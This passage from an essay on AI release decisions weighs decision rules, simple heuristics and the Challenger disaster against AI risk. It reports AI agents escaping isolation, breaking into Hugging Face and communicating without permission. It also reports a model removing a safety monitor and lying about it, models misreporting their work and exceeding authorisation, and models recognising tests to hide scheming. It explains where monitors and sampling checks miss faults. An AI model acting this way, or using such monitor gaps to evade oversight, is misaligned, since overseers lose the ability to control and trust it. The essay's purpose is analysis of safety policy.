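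On 28 September, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". She also described a trade-off between the model's persistence and the danger of unauthorised actions. Mint explains that the model was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up on difficult tasks.

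Jain's bar concerned what the model tended to do, so it was not a capability threshold like those OpenAI has published, which concern what a model can do. Version 2 mentions reliable obedience to instructions as one possible safeguard against a model that acts harmfully, but sets no minimum level for it. Outsiders therefore don't know where the bar was or by how much the model missed it.

They also can't tell how much better the released model was. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it.

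Even so, the decision is better evidence than the precautionary classifications, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch on the eve of its developer conference. Commercial interest could explain part of the decision. Customers don't want an assistant that exceeds its permissions and misreports its work, and OpenAI had disclosed three days earlier that another model had got round its isolation from the internet during training.

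### The case for simple rules

Developers use thresholds partly because they can't calculate the risk. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that when data are limited, simple rules can do better than calculation, even for people who have enough data to calculate.

"Take the best" is a rule for judging which of two things scores higher, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. The person considers clues one at a time, starting with the most reliable, and decides on the first one that distinguishes the two, ignoring the rest. *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?* (Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1999) compared this rule with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs every clue, on 20 sets of real data. Regression was slightly more accurate on the cases used for fitting (77% correct against 75%), but take the best was more accurate on new cases (71%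 against 68%).

A complicated method has more numbers to estimate, and with little data it partly learns the accidents of its sample. Statisticians divide the average squared error of a prediction into two parts, leaving aside pure noise:

expected error = bias² + variance

Bias is a method's average error over many samples, and variance measures how much its answers change from one sample to another. Suppose a simple rule has a bias of 3 and a variance of 4, and a complex one has a bias of 1 and a variance of 16. Their expected squared errors (bias squared plus variance) are 13 and 17, so the simple rule is more accurate. With four times as much data, the variances would fall to about 1 and 4. The errors would then be about 10 and 5, making the complex rule more accurate.

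A complex method can need a great deal of data to beat a simple rule. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested 14 methods of choosing investments against simply dividing the money equally. None was consistently better across seven datasets. They estimated that the standard method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of records to beat an equal split among 25 assets.

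Gigerenzer then worked with economists at the Bank of England on bank failure, a problem closer to catastrophic risk. In *Taking Uncertainty Seriously* (2014), Aikman, Galesic, Gigerenzer and colleagues asked which facts about a bank at the end of 2006 could have been used to predict whether it would fail in the financial crisis. They studied 116 banks in 25 countries, nearly all banks with more than $100 billion in assets.

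The first comparison was between single measures. The leverage ratio is a bank's own capital divided by its total assets. Regulators had preferred a more complicated ratio that weights each asset by its estimated risk, but the leverage ratio was better at picking out the banks that failed.

They then combined several measures in a "fast-and-frugal tree", a short list of yes-or-no questions asked in a fixed order. Any bank with a leverage ratio below 4.1% was immediately classed as vulnerable, regardless of its other measures. This included the Swiss bank UBS, although some of its other ratios looked healthy. For the remaining banks, later questions covered the market value of their capital, their borrowing from other financial firms, and their loans compared with their deposits.

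The tree flagged 82% of the banks that failed and cleared 50% of those that survived. Statistical regressions that used more information did about as well. The study therefore shows that a regulator could use a much simpler method, which is easier to explain and check, and lose little accuracy.

### Whether the banking result carries over

Aikman and colleagues knew which banks had failed when they chose the questions and cut-offs for their tree, but AI developers have to set their thresholds before any catastrophe has shown which abilities matter. Under the formula above, scarce data favour simple rules, but without any data nobody can measure the bias or variance of either method.

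The tree's error rates would also have different consequences for AI models. Suppose one model in 1,000 could cause a catastrophe, and a threshold worked as well as the tree. It would have an 82% chance of catching the dangerous model but would also flag about 500 safe ones. That might be acceptable if a flag meant using 20% more computing for monitoring, but hardly if it meant halting development. A "cannot rule out" rule is therefore easiest to defend when the first response is fairly cheap and reversible, and more expensive measures follow only if the suspicion grows.

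Developers could test their rules against their record of smaller failures. The Hugging Face incident is one case that counts against capability thresholds. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated the model's capabilities. A rule that applies safeguards only to models judged capable enough fails when that judgement is wrong. OpenAI has since set a lower threshold, making monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on every model at least as capable as Sol.

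OpenAI also reports that it later tested its normal safeguards for released models against the incident, and believes they would have prevented it. Checks like this are useful, but a company can defend more easily against an attack it already understands than against a new one.

A rule can be worth having even without such a record, because a published threshold lets outsiders check whether a company kept its promise. They can't do that with a private estimate of risk. The promise has to be specific enough to check, and wording such as "sufficiently minimize" is too vague.

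### Redrawn thresholds and saturated tests

A threshold binds a developer less if the developer can move it when a model comes close. OpenAI has revised its rules more than once. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model with more than a "medium" risk, and that the April 2025 version of its rules allowed the release of high-risk models if they had suitable safeguards.

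The change was smaller than it sounds because the old limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards. But the new rule replaced a score that a model had to reach with a judgement. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic danger because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. Free Press Journal reports that the current revision began while OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing the existing thresholds.

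A developer can have good reasons to revise its rules, since people who wrote them in 2023 had to guess what models would be like in 2026. To show that it did not change a rule just to release a product, the developer could judge its next model by both the old and new versions and publish both results. If only the new version allowed release, the developer would have to explain why the old one was mistaken.

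Tests can also become too easy. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. While taking this test, Astra discovered two unreported flaws and used them in an attack. It still had room to improve on another test, ExploitGym, where it scored 42.4%, according to Android Central.

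A perfect score shows that a model is at least as capable as the test can measure, but not how much more capable it is. A test for the High level therefore can't show whether a model with a perfect score has reached Critical. A developer that waits for proof of danger could miss that the model has reached Critical, while one that has to rule danger out would need to treat the model as Critical or find a harder test, as OpenAI did with its expert assessments.

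Pachocki's proposal to base shared limits on perplexity partly avoids this problem, because perplexity has no maximum score. But The Vanguard USA lists weaknesses that he acknowledges. Nobody knows the lowest possible value, and a limit on perplexity alone would miss progress that comes from reasoning for longer, which can make a model more capable without lowering its perplexity.

In their November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a "cannot rule out" rule does. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the limits could also change as confidence in safety methods grew. Whether the proposal constrained anyone would depend on who decided that confidence had grown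 enough.

### Two arguments for rules of thumb

Grant and Quiggin (2013), in *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, defend cautious rules for people who know that they haven't thought of everything. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who make a decision are aware of only some of its possible outcomes.
2. An expected value calculated from those outcomes leaves out the surprises.
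3. In some kinds of decision, experience suggests that surprises are mostly bad.
4. In those decisions, a rule against options that are open to bad surprises can do better than the calculation.

This suits AI in one respect, because a developer can learn that surprises happen without being able to describe the next one. OpenAI had several in 2026. But companies report alarming surprises more readily than harmless ones, which makes the third premise hard to test. Holding a model back can also lead to bad surprises, for example if attackers get similar abilities elsewhere while defenders are still waiting for the model. The argument supports caution about a release only if releasing is more likely to lead to bad surprises than waiting. That condition seems more likely to hold for an open-weight release than for one the developer can withdraw.

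Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) defend rules of thumb that ignore some unknown consequences. *Heuristics for Clueless Agents* begins with the worry that even an ordinary choice could have enormous, unforeseeable effects on the distant future. Someone who tried to weigh them all might take far too long to decide, or never decide at all. Thorstad and Mogensen distinguish between which action is best and how a person should choose. They argue that it can be rational to choose by a method that simplifies or ignores the distant effects, if the method usually works well enough for the effort it takes.

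Thorstad and Mogensen make this argument about ordinary decisions, for which long deliberation isn't worth the effort. It applies less well to a developer that wants to set aside speculative catastrophes and decide on the risks it can measure. A company that spends months and very large sums on a model has the resources to think about how the model might kill thousands of people. It also isn't clueless in the same way, since it can already describe some of the ways a disaster could happen and test the steps involved.

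Their worry about paralysis does apply to developers. Releasing a model and withholding it both have consequences that nobody can foresee, so a rule against any option that might end in disaster would forbid both. A usable "cannot rule out" rule has to specify the harm, the evidence that would rule it out, and what the developer must do in the meantime. Version 2 specifies the harm fairly well but is much less clear about the evidence that would let a Critical model go ahead.

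## Whether it is safe to assume that present conditions will last

A developer can point to its earlier models as evidence that a new one is safe. Companies have released many capable models since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, huge numbers of people have used them, and no release has caused a catastrophe. Anyone who assumes that present conditions will last can use this record as a guide to the next release.

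### The case for the assumption

A developer needs present conditions to last for much less time than Keynes's investors, who were trying to estimate what a mine would earn ten years later. Anthropic's releases of 22 September and 9 November 2026, for example, were 48 days apart. Attackers and safeguards may not change much in seven weeks, and a developer that notices a change can allow for it in the next release.

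Over short periods, "no change" is often a good forecast. Meteorologists judge other methods against the rule that tomorrow's weather will be like today's, and assuming no change is hard to beat over the next hour or two.

Developers also learn from each release. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) listed real-world testing among the sources it was using to revise its *Preparedness Framework*. Researchers at OpenAI describe a way to find failures that nobody thought to test for. A model searches conversations for signs that an answer did not help the user, including signs users give without realising that something went wrong.

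These are good reasons to rely on the assumption for ordinary faults, which happen often enough to be noticed. But a forecast of "no change" can never predict the first case of anything. Suppose a town has ten one-day storms a year. Someone who always forecasts that tomorrow will be like today misses every storm and wrongly predicts another the day after each one. That is 20 errors a year, so the forecaster is still right on nearly 95% of days.

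Learning from use has a similar gap. A search for unhappy users would probably miss a conversation in which a model gave a terrorist useful help, because the terrorist would have no reason to show dissatisfaction.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that a developer has made 30 releases, that each had the same probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, and that none did. (This example and the ones that follow are illustrations, not estimates.) The chance of 30 clean releases in a row is

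(1 − *p*)³⁰

If *p* were 9.5%, this chance would be 5%, and a larger *p* would make it smaller. So the developer can say with 95% confidence only that *p* is below about 10%. To lower that limit to the earlier break-even probability of 1 in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 clean releases, by the 3/*n* rule used above. At one release a day, that would take more than 800 years.

An upper limit on the risk is not a best guess, and the record is evidence against very high estimates. If every release had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be only about a 0.1% chance of 30 releases without one. But the record does almost nothing to settle the disagreement between the two analysts who put the risk at 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should give the lower one a probability of about 51% after 30 releases without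 a catastrophe. Raising that to 95% would take about 2,900 such releases.

Counting a popular model's conversations instead of releases gives a developer far more data points, but it doesn't lower the upper limit on the next model's risk. If a billion conversations pass without a catastrophe, the upper limit on the risk is about 3 in a billion for each conversation. At that rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next model's billion conversations is 95%. A single release without a catastrophe gives the same limit.

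All of this assumes that the risk stays the same from one release to the next, but it may rise if models become more capable. For example, the first release might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and that chance might double with each later release.

| Release | Chance that it causes a catastrophe | Chance of no catastrophe up to and including it |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.01% | 99.99% |
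| 5th | 0.16% | 99.7% |
| 8th | 1.3% | 97.5% |
| 10th | 5.1% | 90% |
| 11th | 10.2% | 81% |
| 13th | 41% | 38% |

If a developer's first ten releases carry an average catastrophic risk of about 1% each, there is about a 90% chance that none of them causes a catastrophe. If the eleventh release carries a 10% risk, a developer that relied on the earlier average would underestimate that risk by a factor of ten, even if it knew the average exactly.

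The developer could reply that its safeguards are improving as well, so the risk may be falling. If the risk started at 1 in 10,000 and halved with each release, the chance of ten releases without a catastrophe would be about 99.98%, compared with about 90% if it doubled each time. Someone who began by thinking halving and doubling equally likely should therefore raise the chance of halving only to about 53% after ten such releases. Because the absence of a catastrophe is such weak evidence of which way the risk is moving, a developer has to examine the models, the attackers and the safeguards to find out.

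### Why the assumption works better for shares

Keynes's investors could assume that conditions would last through one short period after another, as long as the convention held and they could sell "before there has been time for much to happen".

As long as investors assume that present conditions will last, their belief helps to keep share prices steady. If they all expect a share to fetch 100 next month, they will pay close to 100 for it now, even if the mine behind it is nearly exhausted. But a model's ability to help an attacker doesn't depend on what developers believe about it. Developers' confidence could even add to the danger, for instance if it led them to drop a safeguard or test less.

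Attackers who think a model's filter works may not bother to test it, which can make the model safer. That protection lasts only until someone gets past the filter and tells others.

An investor who sells a share in a mine passes the risk to a buyer, but the mine stays as it was. A developer that withdraws a closed model in time removes the danger from that model, so in this respect it is better placed than the investor. But a great deal can happen with AI in a day, so the developer may have little time to act.

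Many short periods can be dangerous together even if each one looks safe. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 in every two-week period. Over five years, or 130 periods, the risk adds up to about 12%. The public can't escape the risk from model releases after a few periods, as an investor can by leaving the market.

### Challenger and the warnings before it

Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts, NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions and brought every crew home. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the disaster. In an appendix to its report, "Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle" (1986), he wrote that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at around 1 in 100,000.

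NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68. At that rate, 24 flights in a row would all be safe about 70% of the time, so the record in early 1986 was no reason to prefer the managers' figure.

The shuttle's flight record was also worse than it looked. On several flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, although the design allowed for no damage. On one flight the gas eroded a ring to a third of the depth at which it would have failed, and NASA officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman pointed out that a bridge whose beam has cracked a third of the way through has no such safety factor, because the crack shows that the engineers have misunderstood something. He compared relying on earlier flights to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort before the next.

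Conditions then changed, and on the morning of the disaster the joint that failed was at about −2°C. The commission found that the rings had suffered heat damage on all four earlier flights with joints at 17°C or below, and on three of the 20 flights with warmer joints. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters had advised against launching in such cold. Some of them later testified that their managers and NASA had in effect asked them to prove that the launch would be unsafe, although they normally had to prove that it would be safe. Under Keynes's convention, the burden of proof likewise falls on those who expect conditions to change.

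The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied these decisions for her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, although she had expected to find that they knowingly broke them to keep to a schedule. Each time a ring came back damaged, engineers and managers analysed the problem, decided the risk was acceptable and treated that amount of damage as normal from then on. She called this the normalisation of deviance.

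Vaughan's account is relevant to whether convention or commercial interest better explains what developers do. The commission had put more weight on schedule pressure. Vaughan accepted that the pressure existed but thought it worked mainly by shaping what people at NASA saw as normal. If she is right, an organisation can mistake a growing danger for a stable one without anyone deciding to put profit or deadlines before safety.

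Shuttle flights should have been easier to learn from than AI releases, because NASA flew much the same design each time, recovered the boosters and could measure the damage. An AI developer's next model may differ from the last one in ways that nobody has measured.

### Experiments on near misses

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people react to near misses in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, students, NASA staff and contractors judged a fictional manager who had skipped checks on an unmanned spacecraft because time was short. Everyone read about the same decisions, but with one of three endings: the mission succeeded; it failed because of a flaw the manager had not investigated; or the flaw appeared and the spacecraft survived only because the sun happened to be in a favourable position.

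People who read about the lucky escape judged the manager about as favourably as people who read about the plain success, and much more favourably than people who read about the failure. The manager had taken the same risk in all three versions, so the participants were judging the result rather than the decision.

In another experiment, participants driving a simulated Mars rover had to decide whether to continue when a dust storm might be coming. The researchers told everyone the same odds, but also told some participants that the rover had already come through storms unharmed. Those participants were more likely to drive on because those odds felt less dangerous to them. Their estimates of the odds didn't explain the difference.

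In later studies with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that near misses can also make people more cautious. They asked people about insurance and evacuation before a hurricane. People who had heard that earlier storms left a house untouched took fewer precautions, but they took more when the story included a sign of how close the damage had come, such as a tree falling on a neighbour's car. What people learn from a near miss depends on whether they see how close it came to being a disaster.

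These were hypothetical choices by individuals, and a company with a safety team and written rules may behave differently. NASA had both, however.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents (copies of models working on separate tasks) broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds an alert in June.

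| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent reached the internet from a closed environment | An internal team noticed, but the work continued |
| 27 June | A security tool reported suspicious activity | The tests continued |
| 4 to 8 July | The agents' activity put an internal service out of action | Staff fixed known weaknesses, rebuilt the service and resumed the tests |
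| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 19 to 20 July | Another alert led to an investigation | OpenAI stopped the tests and found that its own agents were responsible |

According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own models had caused the breach.

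Some of this looks like the normalisation of deviance. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites an anonymous OpenAI employee who said that models had escaped from test environments before, and that the company always tried to patch the holes. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Patching the holes does not correct that training. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, an essay on the earlier long-running model, thezvi argues more generally that learning from failures works if a developer finds the underlying problem, but that fixing one symptom after another leaves the developer "sitting on a time bomb".

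The NASA managers Vaughan described had seen the damaged rings and decided to accept the risk. By contrast, OpenAI reports that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that agents had been sending each other messages, or how much it mattered. If so, they could not have come to accept the danger, and the main problem was that warnings did not reach the people who could act on them. This account comes from OpenAI itself, but it does little to flatter the company.

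After the breach, OpenAI also acted as though it had narrowly avoided something much worse. It called the incident a "warning shot" and paused some of its training, which a company that accepted such escapes as normal would not do. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company admitted it could have responded sooner to the early signals.

Despite the warnings, a company looking only for catastrophes caused by released models would have found none in July 2026 or any earlier month. But when OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model behind the breach, it found that agents had communicated without permission and tried to get around the limits of their environment more and more often as the run went on. The hazard was measurably rising before anyone outside the company had been harmed.

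### Behaviour in tests and in use

The July breach and other evidence from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to each condition that developers tend to assume will last. One such condition is that a model will behave in use as it did in tests.

Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes joint work with OpenAI on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. A new training method significantly reduced signs of scheming but did not remove them. The improvement was hard to interpret because models were also becoming better at recognising when they were being tested. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* points out that a better score after such training could mean that the model has stopped scheming or that it has learned to hide it.

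Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its testers will see a rate of 2%. If further training leaves the fault untouched but helps the model recognise 95% of tests, they will see 0.5%, and could easily conclude that the training had removed three-quarters of the problem.

Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in use. OpenAI left out many of its usual protections in the July tests because it wanted to measure the models' full ability and believed the environment would contain them. It later built a test based on the incident and found that the tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

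That is a large improvement, but the number of agents matters too. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* cites METR's count of about 1,200 agents that communicated, about 700 of which took part in the attack. If the share had been a hundred times smaller, about seven would still have taken part, and a single agent could have passed on what it found to the rest.

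The tests were a better guide to what the models could do than to how they would behave. In its first statement on the breach, OpenAI (2026) concluded that the hacking abilities it had seen in tests carried over to real systems. A developer therefore has more reason to trust a test that reveals a dangerous ability than one in which a model behaves well.

A model's behaviour may also change during a single task. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that the engineer Daniel Alabi criticised OpenAI for relying on a fixed judgement made at the start of the test. He thinks a model should be assessed again each time it gains new access or tools, as can happen during a long task. Agents in the July tests began with a set exercise and ended up attacking another company, so even an accurate assessment on the first day would soon have been out of date.

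### Attackers, defenders and open-weight models

The abilities available to attackers are changing quickly. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and seven months later it classified Astra as Critical. By OpenAI's definition, a Critical model with the right tools and access can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The seven months are only a rough measure of speed, because the categories are OpenAI's own and the first classification was a precaution.

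In the July breach, the models did in hours what would have taken a skilled human hacker weeks, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Decoder. A safeguard designed to hold out for weeks against human attackers might fail on the first day against such a model.

Defenders have gained as well. Hugging Face's staff and their own AI agents had detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI contacted them, and they were using open-source models to reconstruct what had happened. Nobody has shown which side gains more from each new generation of models, so there is no basis for assuming that the balance will stay the same or that it must get worse.

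Open-weight models limit how long a developer can assume that attackers cannot get a comparable model elsewhere. In August 2026, OpenAI expected that many other models, including open ones, would soon match the abilities seen in the breach. If open models are still less than a year behind, as they were in 2025, filters on a capable model give defenders some months to prepare, but can do little to prevent misuse once an open model with the same ability is freely available.

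As open-weight models catch up with a closed model, the closed model's marginal risk falls, and its developer can truthfully report this as an improvement even while the total danger to the public is rising.

### Whether safeguards keep working

Isolation has a poor record as a safeguard. Agents reached the internet in May and again by 8 July, the day OpenAI finished rebuilding the service, and a different model got out in September. OpenAI had tested the July environment and believed it was secure, but the agents combined flaws that nobody knew about. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI concluded in November that it can't rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models.

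OpenAI now relies more on monitoring, which was not running during the July tests. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the company later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its new monitors switched on. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to stop them.

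The replay is encouraging, but Diario TI's *OpenAI* notes that the company carried out the reconstruction itself and has published no independent check. OpenAI said in its August report that it had used lessons from the investigation to make a monitor better at finding the kinds of behaviour involved. If the October monitors build on that work, the replay partly tests them on behaviour that OpenAI had already studied.

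The escape in September, which monitors caught within 15 minutes, is better evidence because OpenAI didn't know about it in advance, but it was only one case.

Alerts only help if somebody acts on them. OpenAI had alerts in both June and July, and the tests continued after the June one. The company has since told staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In September, the company took two and a half hours to stop the job. With an alert 30 minutes after the July escape and an equally slow response, OpenAI would have stopped the agents about three hours after the escape, still well before the breach.

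That margin depends on how fast the models work. If the time from escape to serious harm started at 30 hours and halved every six months, a team that needed three hours to detect and stop an escape would be too slow after about 20 months. A team that followed the new rule exactly and needed only one hour would be too slow after about two and a half years. The monitoring could fail because the models had become faster, even if the monitors worked as well as they did at the start.

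Monitors may also miss new kinds of behaviour. Diario TI explains that OpenAI first uses probes that need little computing power to look for worrying patterns inside the model, and that more thorough reviewers check what the probes flag. OpenAI doesn't yet know how well the probes detect unknown kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the reviewers a random 5% of everything the probes let through. If the probes miss a new fault in 50 conversations, the reviewers have a 92% chance of seeing at least one of them. If the fault appears in only one conversation, the chance is 5%. Random checks are therefore likely to miss a rare fault, even though a single instance might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

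### Which releases and which intervals

The longer the assumption has to hold, the more wrong it can be. If, for example, the danger from a given kind of release doubled every six months, a developer that treated it as constant would face a danger about 5% higher than it assumed after two weeks and 20% higher after seven weeks. The danger would be four times as high as assumed after a year and 64 times as high after three years.

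For a minor update to a closed model, a developer can reasonably assume that present conditions will last for a few weeks at a time, provided it has checked that the update adds no dangerous abilities, is watching for trouble, and can withdraw the model before serious harm occurs. A mistake would then probably be small, and the developer could correct it.

It is less safe to assume that present conditions will last when the developer releases a new frontier model, even if it plans to review the model just as soon. Attackers may change little in a month, but the record of earlier models provides little evidence about a model with new capabilities. The long-running model and the agents in the July tests both behaved in ways that OpenAI had not anticipated from its experience with their predecessors. The developer therefore needs direct evidence about the new model.

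It is also unsafe to assume that present conditions will last when a model is kept inside the company. The main model behind the July breach was never meant for the public. A company can switch off an internal model more easily, but this helps only if staff notice in time that something is wrong.

Whether it is safe to assume that present conditions will last depends as much on the kind of harm as on the kind of release. A cyberattack may become visible within hours or days, so a month without one is at least some evidence that the model is not causing this harm. Someone who used a model to help make a biological weapon might need a year to carry out an attack. A developer releasing a new model every seven weeks would release about seven more before it could learn whether the first had helped. Withdrawing the first model then would not remove the knowledge the attacker had gained. Short intervals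 between releases therefore weaken the case for the assumption when harms take this long to appear.

A developer that releases a model's weights cannot recall them, so it must assume that the model will stay harmless indefinitely, whatever training methods and tools people invent later. That assumption can be defensible for a model that falls far short of any dangerous ability even after determined retraining, or for one that adds almost nothing to what models already in circulation can do, but not for a model whose safety depends on filters, which users can remove, or on attackers not becoming more capable.

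## Which option should be the default

A developer that can't safely assume present conditions will last must still decide what to do with its model, and withholding it is one of the choices. If the evidence doesn't settle the decision, the outcome depends on the default option, which is what the developer does unless someone gives it a good enough reason to do otherwise. Decision theorists have developed several rules for choosing when people have only a range of probabilities, or none at all. These rules lead to different choices, and under one of them the default alone can determine the decision.

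### One release under different rules

Suppose a new model may be safe or unsafe. The developer can release it to everyone, release it only to vetted users, or withhold it. The payoffs below are invented and include gains and losses to everyone affected.

| Option | If the model is safe | If it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | 10 | −1,000 |
| Limited release | 6 | −5 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 |

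The evidence is consistent with any probability of "unsafe" between 0.1% and 20%. If *p* is that probability, the expected value is 10 − 1,010*p* for full release and 6 − 11*p* for limited release. Full release is better only when *p* is below about 0.4%. That threshold lies inside the range, so a developer can't decide by expected value without first picking a value of *p* that the evidence doesn't support.

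Maximin, a rule associated with the mathematician Abraham Wald, needs no probabilities. The developer chooses the option whose worst payoff is highest. Withholding can't do worse than 0, so the developer withholds. Even if limited release gained 6 million units when the model was safe, the developer would give that up to avoid a possible loss of 5.

L. J. Savage proposed a less pessimistic rule, minimax regret, in 1951. Regret measures how much worse an option turns out than the best option would have. If the model is safe, full release is best, and the regret is 4 for limited release and 10 for withholding. If it is unsafe, withholding is best, and the regret is 5 for limited release and 1,000 for full release. The developer chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is limited release.

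Minimax regret accounts for missed benefits, but an option that nobody would choose can change which plan it selects. Adding a fourth plan that loses 20 if the model is safe and gains 6 if it is unsafe raises the largest regret from limited release to 11. The largest regret from withholding stays at 10, so under this rule the developer should now withhold. It is hard to see why a bad plan should affect the choice between the other plans.

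Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a rule in 1989 that uses the whole range of probabilities. The developer calculates each option's expected value under every probability in the range, notes the lowest, and picks the option whose lowest value is highest. The lowest value for full release is −192, at a probability of 20%. The lowest value for limited release is 3.8, so the developer chooses limited release.

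The rule also fits the common choices with Ellsberg's urn, because both times people pick the bet with the better guaranteed chance.

| What the developer compares | Full release | Limited release | Withholding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value at 0.1% | 8.99 | 5.99 | 0 | Full release |
| Expected value at 20% | −192 | 3.8 | 0 | Limited release |
| Worst payoff (maximin) | −1,000 | −5 | 0 | Withholding |
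| Largest regret (minimax regret) | 1,000 | 5 | 10 | Limited release |
| Lowest expected value (Gilboa and Schmeidler) | −192 | 3.8 | 0 | Limited release |

In this example, only the upper end of the range matters under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. The developer would choose full release if the upper end were below 0.4% and would withhold if it were above about 55%. Anyone who can get an alarming estimate accepted as reasonable, or get one excluded, can therefore change the decision.

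Limited release does well here partly because, under the invented numbers, it keeps more than half of the gain and avoids nearly all of the harm. If vetted users leaked access and the loss rose from 5 to 50, a developer following either minimax regret or Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule would withhold the model. The argument for limited release therefore depends on evidence that the limits on access work.

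### Who has to prove what

In the 1980s, the economist Truman Bewley proposed the rule that a person leaves the default only for an option that is better under every probability in the range.

With the same evidence, payoffs and rule, the developer's choice depends on the default. If the default is full release, the developer keeps it, because it is better than both alternatives at a probability of 0.1%. If the default is withholding, the developer moves to limited release, which is better than withholding at every probability from 0.1% to 20%. It does not move to full release, which is much worse than either at 20%.

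Under this rule, the choice of default therefore determines who has the burden of proof. Critics have to show that every reasonable estimate is above 0.4% if full release is the default, and the developer has to show that every reasonable estimate is below 0.4% if limited release is. Neither side can do this with a range as wide as the one in the example, so the default option is chosen in either case.

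Bewley's rule and Keynes's persistence assumption both favour keeping the current course until there is a reason to change it. But the persistence assumption is a belief that conditions will last, and someone can follow Bewley's rule without that belief, only because they think a contested guess is a poor reason to change course.

It isn't obvious whether releasing a model or withholding it is the default. Before a launch, no outsider has the model, so withholding it could be considered the status quo. Inside the company, a launch date and waiting customers can make release feel like the default, as the flight schedule did the night before Challenger's last launch. The law can also set the default. A medicine normally needs a regulator's approval before it can be sold, while most software doesn't need anyone's approval.

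Choosing the default that would do less harm if it were wrong can do more harm on average, because the smaller mistake may be much more frequent. Here, wrongly withholding a safe model does 10 units of harm, and wrongly releasing an unsafe one to everybody does 1,000. If the probability that the model is unsafe is 0.1%, always withholding does 9.99 units of harm on average, and always releasing does 1. At 20%, the figures are 8 and 200. The size of the worst mistake is a good reason for caution only when that mistake isn't extremely unlikely, and judging that requires a probability that nobody can estimate reliably.

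OpenAI's recent statements put the burden of proof on developers. In a post on international rules, described in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement by AI "unless and until it can be done safely". OpenAI's essay of 30 November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, goes further, saying it would be better never to build superintelligence than to build it in a way that gives up human control. The essay also concedes that interpreting shared standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment". A developer that judges whether it has met its own burden of proof is much less constrained than these statements suggest.

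### The value of keeping options open

None of the four calculations above accounts for the possibility that the developer will change its mind later. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why that matters in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the choice of whether to build on a piece of wild land. Someone who preserves the land can still build on it next year, but can't restore it after building. If people expect to learn more about what the land is worth, preserving it has extra value because it lets them use what they learn. This holds even for someone who has no particular dislike of risk.

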